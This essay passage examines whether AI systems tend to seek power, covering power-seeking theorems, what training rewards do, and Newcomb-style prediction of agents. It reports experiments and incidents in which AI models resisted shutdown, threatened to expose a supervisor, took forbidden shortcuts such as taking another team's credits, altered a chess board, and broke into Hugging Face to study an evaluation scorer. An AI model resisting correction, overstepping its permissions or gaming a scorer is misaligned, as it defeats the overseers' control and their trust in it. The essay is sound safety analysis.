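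Suppose a woman is training for a marathon and one morning stops wanting to run it. She trained while she had the goal and has no reason to train now that she has lost it, so she never neglected a goal she had.

The argument is persuasive when a goal simply fades, but weaker when the agent has to act to change it. The runner might be offered a pill that would remove her wish to run. When she decides whether to take it, she still wants to finish the marathon, and she can see that the pill would make finishing less likely. If nothing else is at stake, refusing it is an ordinary means to her goal.

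Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its goal. They conclude that the ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose an agent can either make 100 paperclips, which earn 1 point each under its current goal, or switch to a goal that gives 1,000 points for doing nothing. Under its current goal, making paperclips scores 100 and switching scores 0, so it keeps its goal. If it judged each option by the goal it would have afterwards, switching would score 1,000, so it would switch. An agent that didn't foresee the effects of rewriting itself might change its goal by accident. An observer who expects an agent to preserve its goal is therefore assuming that it foresees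 these effects and judges them by its current goal, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

Even an agent that evaluates the future by its current goal will sometimes change that goal. In an example from Gallow, an agent wants to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores the original goal. The agent should press the left button, since it can then do so every other turn, while an agent that protected its goal would never press it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions more realistic exceptions, in which other agents respond to an agent's goals. For example, a trader whom nobody trusts might gain by coming to care about keeping promises.

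A commenter on the LessWrong post about the timing problem thought the dispute was only about the word "goal". They worried about an AI that wants something incompatible with human values as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such an AI would presumably refuse a pill that made it want something else, whether or not rationality requires it to. This is a fair reply if training produces AIs with such firm wants. But if it produces AIs whose wants drift, an observer who predicted that they would preserve their goals would be wrong, however rational the AIs were.

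### A better distribution over goals

Tarsney and Gallow both end by asking for more information about the goals AI systems will have. Tarsney says the useful next step would be to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when it might fail and suffer badly for it, which requires a well-supported distribution over the utility functions the agent might have. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what future AI systems will want, and on whether they will want anything at all.

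A commenter on Gallow's draft went further, arguing that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one produced by the training procedures people actually use. This would give "most goals" a definite meaning, just as training the taxi network 100 times gave one to "most policies". Suppose a developer trained 100 systems in the same way, varying only the random seed, and offered each a choice between eliminating and raising. If 90 chose to eliminate, the observer could expect the next system from that procedure to do the same with about 90% probability. She wouldn't need to know why, or whether the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

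A record of past choices supports forecasts only about similar systems and similar choices. The developer can repeatedly test how a system responds to small prizes, but can't safely test how it responds to an offer of near-absolute power. A system that is easily satisfied when the prizes are small may be harder to satisfy when the stakes are larger. To predict what it would do if offered such power, the observer would need evidence that what the system wants stays the same as its options grow.

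## Whether trained AI systems show the predicted features

Researchers have tested AI systems with smaller opportunities than near-absolute power, such as the chance to block a shutdown or spend another team's budget. These experiments are relevant to the power-seeking theorems only if the theorems apply to trained systems. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work.

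A trained system follows whichever policy its training found, and there may be much better ones. Nobody knows how far its policy is from optimal, so the observer doesn't know what tolerance to use in her calculations. She may also be wrong about the goal, because a system trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward.

### What a reward does during training

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task for no reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it reliably took the reward and left the pizza. The essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't build a model of the environment. In these methods, the agent tries an action, and the training algorithm uses the reward to change how likely the agent is to take that action again.

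Suppose a warehouse robot is equally likely to deliver a parcel or stand still, and only a delivery earns a reward, of 1. In the simplest version of the method, with a step size of 1, one delivery raises the probability of delivering from 50% to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. The reward has no other effect, and the robot's network need not receive it as an input. A reward of 1,000 for altering the delivery counter would not affect a robot that never tries altering it. After training, such a robot may keep delivering parcels and leave the counter alone, even when it could easily change the count.

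Critics reply that today's language models often exploit flaws in the programs that score them, which looks like pursuing reward. But if a system found a flaw during training, the reward would have reinforced the exploit whether or not the system cared about reward. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to test whether the system also pursues new ways of getting reward that training never reinforced. Until then, an observer can't infer a system's goal from its training reward.

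### Retargetable decision-makers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) present a result that doesn't require optimality. It applies to any procedure that turns a setting into a choice. The setting might be the reward function that developers give a training algorithm, and the choice might be what the resulting agent does. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some swap within the setting always turns a preference for the first set into a preference for the second. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many rearrangements of the setting favour the second set as favour the first.

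For example, suppose Pac-Man's behaviour depends on a setting from 1 to 6. He walks into the ghost if the setting is 1 and escapes otherwise. He isn't maximising anything, but changing the setting from 1 to any other number saves him, so he escapes under five of the six settings. A procedure that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

The forecast depends on what the settings control. Suppose that the player in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge starts with five possible actions, and all but climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the settings assign rewards to individual actions, a fatal action has the highest reward in four-fifths of the orderings, so the agent usually dies. If they assign rewards to what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most of them favour survival, because a living player can reach many more screens.

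Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable. The reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN can't train an agent to leave the game's first room, whatever rewards the items carry. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms will find a sword. If it trains agents to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it train them to leave. On this view, today's systems may not seek much power because their training can't yet produce the complicated plans this requires, and better training will remove that limit.

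This avoids the problem of the unknown tolerance, since the procedure can be far from optimal. But it is still a count of the rewards developers could have used, while an observer wants to know about the one they did use. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable, and aren't concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests. They also say it is speculative to infer that training with a reward produces an agent with an internal goal.

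### Goals that fit the training data

Developers usually reward behaviour they want, which rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what an observer can predict about the goals that remain. They divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent's trained behaviour is optimal for it in every visited state. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any training-compatible goal.

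They consider an agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown pays its reward once, while the agent can return to some other states again and again. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of these states, with later visits discounted and a visit on the next step counting as 1. If no reward is negative, returning there is worth at least V times its reward on the scale where shutdown is worth its own reward. So if shutdown is the best choice,

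reward for shutdown ≥ V × reward for the other state

If V is above 1, shutdown must have the higher reward, so swapping the two rewards makes carrying on better. The swap doesn't change the reward of any state the agent visited in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. Ignoring ties, if there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, the same fraction as in the count of end states.

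V has to be above 1, and whether it is depends on the discount factor. For a state that the agent can reach in four steps and revisit every five, V is 1.78 if γ = 0.9 but only 0.76 if γ = 0.8. The proof also requires nonnegative rewards. An agent that loses a point for every step it spends running does best to shut down, and swapping two negative rewards may not change that. Finally, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

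Their most doubtful assumption is that all the compatible goals are equally likely. Thorstad's objection to rearranging rewards applies here too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he points out that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will almost certainly not steal an unattended albino snake, though the situation is new. He argues that AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

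One of Krakovna and Kramar's own examples supports part of this objection. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one its trainers intended, which is the danger Krakovna and Kramar describe. But a goal with random rewards in new states would suggest arbitrary behavior, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know which simple feature the agent was likely to pick up.

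Training might also favour power-seeking goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with a badly chosen long-term goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high reward and training would reinforce the goal. This is possible, but like the snake example, it is an argument about what training is likely to produce. Measuring how often training produces such goals requires experiments.

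### What a fair test needs

A system might block its own shutdown to finish a task, because it misunderstood its instructions, or because it learned from text full of characters who fight to survive. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from confusion, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that a system is misaligned.

To test for a shared feature fairly, a researcher has to name it in advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes the criticism that researchers find worrying behaviour by looking for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unknown. If someone tries 50 scenarios and each has a 2% chance of producing a misleading result, there is a 64% chance of at least one misleading result.

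The feature must also improve the agent's performance by more than the agent's tolerance. If a system can finish its work equally well without extra resources, the theory doesn't predict that it will acquire any, so it isn't evidence against the theory if the system doesn't.

The researcher then needs a control that removes the benefit and changes as little else as possible. If a system blocks shutdown to finish a task, it should stop blocking once the task is finished. If it blocks shutdown because it misread its instructions, clearer instructions should change its behavior.

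Imitation is harder to rule out. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, for instance because a replacement would lose unfinished work. The model then argued against shutdown in new scenarios, most strongly when the training answers gave the most explicit first-person reasons. Fortune (2026) reports a similar explanation for a University of California experiment in which models acted to keep other models running, namely that they may have been reproducing a human instinct to protect others. Testing whether such behavior stops when its benefit is removed only partly rules out imitation, since people in stories also act for reasons, and a model imitating them might stop too.

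### Answers to written scenarios

InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 written scenarios about shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hidden behaviour, strategic good behaviour and deception. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it shows the behaviour. The reported rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran it on copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at 16 points in its training. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

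| Point in training | Rate |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate fell between the first and final stages, although it should have risen if reinforcement learning generally made systems seek power. Thirteen scenarios changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

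These rates depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 75% of the answers at the first stage and 88.2% at the last, exactly the shares that GPT-4o scored as negative. At both stages, the average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. Both results would occur if Gemini had given every answer a zero. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that agreement rose because the final answers are easier to classify, but it may have risen only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers and Gemini flagged almost none.

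The benchmark also lacks a condition in which the behaviour brings no benefit, and some scenarios invite it. In one, the model is asked how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference, including through steps that people might not notice. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports a rate of 81.7% for Qwen3-30B Instruct when a short addition to the prompt encouraged such behaviour, and 2.8% when the addition discouraged it. InstrumentalEval therefore seems to measure largely how a model interprets the user's request.

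### Shutdown during a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports a test of 13 models that could act as well as write. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked each model to solve a list of mathematical problems. Partway through, the model learned that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

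The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause with a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of these conditions:

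| Condition | Complied with shutdown |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, without advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn the model and tell it to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above the task and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same clear instructions, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

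The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance, because the team counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. A model failed if it first tried to save its answers. Some models also failed because they thought the right way to shut down was to stop altogether. With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their runs too. Given no failures in a thousand runs, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

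In the control condition (last row), shutdown no longer prevented the model from finishing its task, and resistance disappeared even with the original instructions. This counts against a standing wish to survive. The fourth row does too, since the threat of replacement should have triggered such a wish.

A commenter objected that "ambiguous instructions" was the wrong explanation. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any unfinished task, so a model that avoids it for that reason is doing what Bostrom and Omohundro described, even if a clear instruction can override it. One of the investigators replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, because the model had a particular task and shutdown would prevent it from finishing. He saw no evidence that training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

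The commenter is right that the theory describes the narrow kind, since an agent that values survival only as a means has no reason to resist once its work is done. But the investigator is right that an observer who knows only that a model is capable can't predict whether it will resist. The observer also needs to know whether the model has unfinished work and which instruction it puts first. She can't assume the order, because Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

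Other evidence for self-preservation is weaker. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in invented crises. In one, Claude 4 read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". It notes that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal in these scenarios, and that models sometimes reasoned about the organisation's interests instead of their own.

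*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes some of these problems. The test gives a model performance figures for a deployed system and a possible replacement. The model plays the deployed system in the first version, the replacement in the second, and a neutral judge in the third. The figures are the same each time, so a model that defends whichever system it is playing is responding to the role and not to the evidence. This separates self-preservation from an honest judgement about performance, though a model could still have learned from people that they defend their jobs.

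### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the best controlled of these experiments. It tested ten models on seven office tasks, such as preventing a cloud service from running out of credit or saving the results of a computation before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown controls. The instructions never suggested the shortcut. A program checked the files and records afterwards, so the results don't depend mainly on a judge's interpretation of what the models wrote.

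Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The published totals and differences imply these counts:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical stakes and talk of the agent's existence | 3 |
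| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The two "allowed" conditions differ only in whether the shortcut helps, so the split of 17 cases to one is good evidence that usefulness matters. Describing higher stakes made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't simply responding to a dramatic story. Confusion doesn't explain most cases either. Of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first in 74 and had opened a document stating the relevant rule or limit in 69.

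The theory doesn't predict a shortcut when the official procedure works, because a model can complete the task almost as well without one. The last condition is the strongest test, since a model can complete the task only by breaking the rules. A system optimizing only for task completion would take the shortcut whenever it could, but the models took it in 18% of these runs. If completion is worth 1 point and the shortcut would have secured it, they fell short of the maximum score by an average of 0.82 points.

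The models that did not use the shortcut may have been far from optimal, or their goals may have included following the rules. Some may also have been unable to make the shortcut work. The records suggest that rules mattered. GLM-5.1 took the missing 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. To predict this difference, an observer would have had to know how much weight each model's goals gave to following the rules.

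The models also differed widely overall. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. So not all capable models behave this way, at least in tasks like these. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the three tasks with the most shortcuts and blocked the official procedure again. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only four of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. Reporting gave them another acceptable way to finish, and adding an option like this can change which action is predicted.

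A chess experiment shows a similar pattern. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report in which AI agents playing against Stockfish sometimes altered the board, especially after someone told them they couldn't win by normal play. Knowing that a system has no honest way to reach its goal gives much better grounds for expecting a shortcut than knowing only that the system is capable. Even when they had no honest way, most of the models in *Instrumental Choices* usually didn't take the shortcut.

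### Two reports from August 2026

Incidents outside such experiments are useful because nobody designed them to support the theory, but they have no control group. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%.

The 8% figure counts actions that nobody permitted, whether or not they would help with many goals, so it doesn't measure power-seeking. It is evidence against the claim that nearly all capable agents share a feature only if the runs gave the agents a strong reason to show that feature. In that case, 8% is far too low for the claim to hold, unless most of the agents also had a reason to hold back. The theory makes no prediction about runs that gave agents no strong reason to show the feature. At a rate of 8%, at least one unsanctioned action is still very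 likely in 50 independent runs, so a feature can be a serious problem even if most agents don't share it.

The same month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a more serious incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

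Knowing how a scorer works helps with almost any scored task, so this is a plausible example of a means that serves many goals. To get this information, the agents took control of something they had no permission to use. Their behavior seems closer to the pursuit of reward that Turner's essay questions, which is different from wanting to survive or to disempower people. Training may also just have reinforced earlier attempts to study scorers.

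About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which is a majority but far from all of them. Those that stayed out may have had less opportunity or left the work to others. The agents were also exchanging messages, so their joining is much weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be.

METR identified the motive after the event. Researchers could test this explanation by running new agents in a secure copy of the evaluation and giving half of them an exact description of how the scorer works. If the original agents broke in to get this information, those that already have it should break in much less often. If both halves break in equally often, the explanation is probably wrong.

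## Agents that know they are being predicted

An AI agent that can study the program scoring it can presumably also study the people who forecast its behaviour. In most of the earlier examples, nobody told the agent the forecast, so it could not react to it. Philosophers have argued for half a century about agents who know that someone has predicted their choice, mainly because of a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

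### One box or two

A player sees two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, or left it empty if he expected her to take both.

The predictor doesn't need to foresee which hand she will use or how long she will hesitate. He only needs to know whether she will take one box or two, and he could work that out from knowing which of two arguments she finds convincing. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published the puzzle, sets out both in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). They rely on the same payoffs:

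| Player's choice | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory*, the player treats her own choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same two figures. Under *causal decision theory*, she counts only what her choice can cause. Whether the money is in the box is already settled, and in each column of the table she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

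The predictor can therefore be confident about both evidential and causal agents, but has to make opposite forecasts for them. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls evidential agents "quite predictable" for this reason, so they find the box full. Causal agents are just as predictable and find it empty. Both want as much money as possible, so the predictor has to know how a player evaluates her options as well as what she wants. Philosophers still dispute which decision theory is correct, as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) shows, but the predictor doesn't need to know the answer.

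The forecast for the evidential reasoner is more robust. Suppose neither player minds losing up to $2,000 by her own reckoning. An evidential reasoner will still take one box, because taking both loses her $979,000. A causal reasoner loses only $1,000 by leaving the transparent box behind, so she might take one box or both.

People may not reason elsewhere as they do about the boxes. In an example from Nozick, a man knows that one of two men is his father, and that one of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also gives them scholarly habits. He would slightly prefer to be a scholar than a baseball player. Choosing baseball would be evidence that his father was the man without the gene, but it can't change who his father is, and Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. Many people who would take one box probably agree, so a predictor who labelled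 them all evidential reasoners would wrongly expect them to choose baseball.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine about the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the problem impossible. A few chose another option, such as taking only the $1,000 or selling the contents unseen for $10,000. A predictor who had considered only the two listed options would not have predicted these choices.

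A predictor could forecast one box for everybody and be right about 71% of the readers who picked one of the two options. That is above 50.05%, the minimum accuracy at which several readers calculated they would take one box, but their calculation assumes that he is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. This predictor always fills the box, so a player who knows his method gets $1,001,000 by taking both, whichever decision theory she follows. If all the players knew his method, he would be wrong about every one who wanted the most money.

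### When an agent gains by proving the forecast wrong

Suppose an observer tells an agent that it will show a certain feature. Let Δ be what the agent loses by leaving the feature, meaning the difference in value between its best policy and its best policy without the feature. This is the same comparison as the gap for a single action. Let b be what the agent gains by proving the forecast wrong. The agent does best to leave the feature when

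b > Δ

Suppose the friend driving to the airport enjoys proving his passenger wrong, and doing so is worth 5 points to him, as much as saving five minutes. If she announces that he will take the riverside road, he can take the ring road instead, which takes one minute longer. Here Δ is 1, less than the 5 points he gains, so he takes the ring road. If she announces that he will use the tunnel, he still uses it, because the best route that avoids it takes 20 minutes longer.

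Any road she names will be the wrong one. If she names the ring road, he takes the riverside road, which he already preferred. But every good route goes through the tunnel, so she can tell him he'll use the tunnel and still be right. In general, if every policy with one feature also has a coarser one, an agent can't drop the coarser feature without also dropping the finer one. The agent therefore loses at least as much by dropping the coarser feature, and a forecast of that feature can withstand a b at least as large.

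The forecast becomes less certain. The friend now loses 20 − 5 = 15 points by avoiding the tunnel. With a tolerance of 2 points, he can avoid it with probability up to 2/15, or about 13%, compared with 10% when he doesn't care about the forecast. In general, the limit rises from ε/Δ to ε/(Δ − b), as long as b is smaller than Δ.

Some agents place a high value on proving a forecast wrong. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote to the magazine that he would take both boxes to strike a blow for free will, even though he expected to lose a million dollars by doing so. An observer who assumed that he cared only about money would have been wrong about him. But a predictor who had read his letter would expect him to take both boxes and would leave the opaque one empty. A predictor can thus anticipate an agent's wish to defy it, provided that it keeps the forecast secret.

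More often, b depends on what other people do with the forecast. If thieves hear that the friend always uses the tunnel and wait for him there, avoiding the tunnel may be worth far more than 20 points.

The same comparison applies to the signs people use to judge each other. Suppose a lender notices that people who apply in the morning repay more often, and announces that it will favour them. If a loan is worth $200 to an applicant and applying in the morning costs her $5 in lost time, she will apply in the morning whether or not she can repay. The lender then learns very little from the hour at which someone applies. Five years of paid bills would remain a useful sign if faking them cost more than $200.

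### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in another paper, replied that a forecaster can allow for this reaction. Simon's example was an election poll that changes how people vote.

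Suppose a road authority publishes the share of drivers it expects to use a tunnel. Some drivers stay away if they expect a queue, so the actual share depends on the published one:

| Published forecast | Drivers who use the tunnel |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 45% |

The authority is wrong if it publishes 90%, but right if it publishes 60%. To see why such a forecast must exist, write R(P) for the actual share when the published share is P. The actual share can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(P) − P is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1. If R is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly, then R(P) − P can't jump over zero. It must equal zero somewhere, and at that point, called a *fixed point*,

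R(P) = P

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities at once.

Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a crowd, because drivers differ in how much traffic they will put up with, so a slightly higher forecast deters only a few more. With 1,000 drivers, the actual share moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so the authority may have to accept a small error. But if all the drivers stayed away whenever the forecast was 50% or more, any forecast below 50% would fill the tunnel and any other would empty it, so no published forecast would be right. A single driver who reacts to a definite forecast creates the same kind of jump, so the theorem doesn't help the friend's passenger name a road.

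Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the authority still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, including how much people believe the forecast. Without that knowledge, the authority could publish each day's actual share as the next day's forecast. In the example, starting from 90%, this gives 45%, 67.5%, 56% and 62%, approaching 60%. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, with 60% still the correct forecast, the forecasts would end up alternating between 0% and 100% and be wrong every day.

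A modern answer is to learn the forecasts from data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when R is unknown and has jumps. The algorithm chooses each forecast partly at random. For the drivers who all have the same limit, the authority could publish 49% on half the days and 50% on the other half. The average forecast is then 49.5%, and the average share of drivers in the tunnel is 50%. But this accuracy is weak, because the tunnel is full whenever the forecast is 49% and empty whenever it is 50%.

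Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be correct in this sense and still be almost uninformative. Suppose a bank's chance of failing always equals the published forecast, because depositors withdraw their money when they expect a failure. A forecast of 50% will be correct, since half of such banks will fail, but it doesn't help anyone tell which half. A forecast of 0% will also be correct, since no bank will fail. The average squared error is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0 for the second.

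Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", as in bank runs, and people who do the opposite "hermits", as in traffic jams. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even if she couldn't have made a correct private one. She then partly chooses the outcome, so being right is poor evidence that she understood what people would otherwise have done.

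### Death in Damascus

In some cases, no definite forecast of an agent's choice stays correct once the agent knows it. The best-known example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier from very reliable predictions (the web page *Death in Damascus* reprints the passage). The man dies only if the book correctly names the city he will be in.

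Suppose living is worth 10 points to him, and he otherwise likes the two cities equally. Then Δ is 0 and b is 10. If he reads "Aleppo" in the book, he will stay in Damascus, and if he reads "Damascus", he will leave, so either entry becomes false once he reads it. If he instead decides by tossing a coin whose result nobody can foresee, he survives half the time, and a forecast of 50% for each city stays true even after he hears it.

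Even if the man can't read the book, knowing which decision theory he follows isn't enough to predict where he will go. Suppose the book is right 99% of the time. An evidential reasoner expects 0.1 points in either city, so he has no reason to prefer one. A causal reasoner who leans towards Aleppo takes this as evidence that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo. To fill in the book, the predictor would need to know something else about him, such as which way he usually runs when frightened.

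A third person can still predict a lot. If she sees the man read the book, she can predict that he will go to the city it doesn't name, as long as she doesn't give him a reason to change his mind.

### Agents that learn while others predict them

A prediction can affect what an agent learns even if the agent doesn't understand that it is being predicted. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a driverless car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving may then look well worth the extra travel time. But if a fleet of these cars always drives carefully, people learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Their prediction is coarse too, because they don't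 need to know exactly what any car will do.

Bell and colleagues model this with a smaller version of Newcomb's problem, in which the transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque one holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability q, he fills the opaque box with probability q. On average, taking one box then earns 10q and taking both earns 10q + 5. The policy as a whole earns

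q × 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever q is, the agent earns 5 more on any single occasion by taking both. A learning algorithm that rates individual actions by their results will therefore take both boxes more and more often, until its average earnings fall to 5.

The paper proves that any such learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy if it comes to pick its highest-rated actions and its ratings become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if each of its actions is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so an observer who expected training to find the best policy would predict the wrong choice.

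This case also falls outside the ε/Δ limit on large errors. If the policy is held fixed, taking one box earns the agent 5 points less than taking both, yet an agent that always takes one box earns the most. The limit holds only when the policy affects rewards and later states solely through the agent's actions, so an observer who wants to use it should check whether anyone in the environment is responding to the policy itself.

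The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If he predicts each action with 99% accuracy, taking one box is followed by more money on average, and an ordinary learner can discover this from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected reward. The result also depends on the learner. Bell and colleagues note that an agent that rates whole policies instead of single actions will usually settle on the best policy it has considered, which here is taking one box.

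Some learners never settle on a policy, even when a ratifiable one exists. Every environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy if its reactions are continuous, by a fixed-point theorem related to the one used for published forecasts. But a learner that nearly always takes its highest-rated action can't settle in Death in Damascus, because whichever city it favours becomes the worse one.

Bell and colleagues also tested an agent on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move as often as the agent does. The agent gained 1 point for a win and lost 10 for a loss. In five runs it kept switching between moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. The researchers believe it will never reach steady frequencies, though they couldn't prove this. Even so, an observer can predict the order of the switches, because when the agent has mostly played rock, so has its opponent,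 and paper becomes the agent's highest-rated move.

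## What safety decisions these predictions can support

An observer who knows that the agent will switch from rock to paper can't do much with this unless she also has some idea when. Similarly, even a correct prediction that an AI system will eventually cause trouble doesn't help a safety engineer decide which alarm to install.

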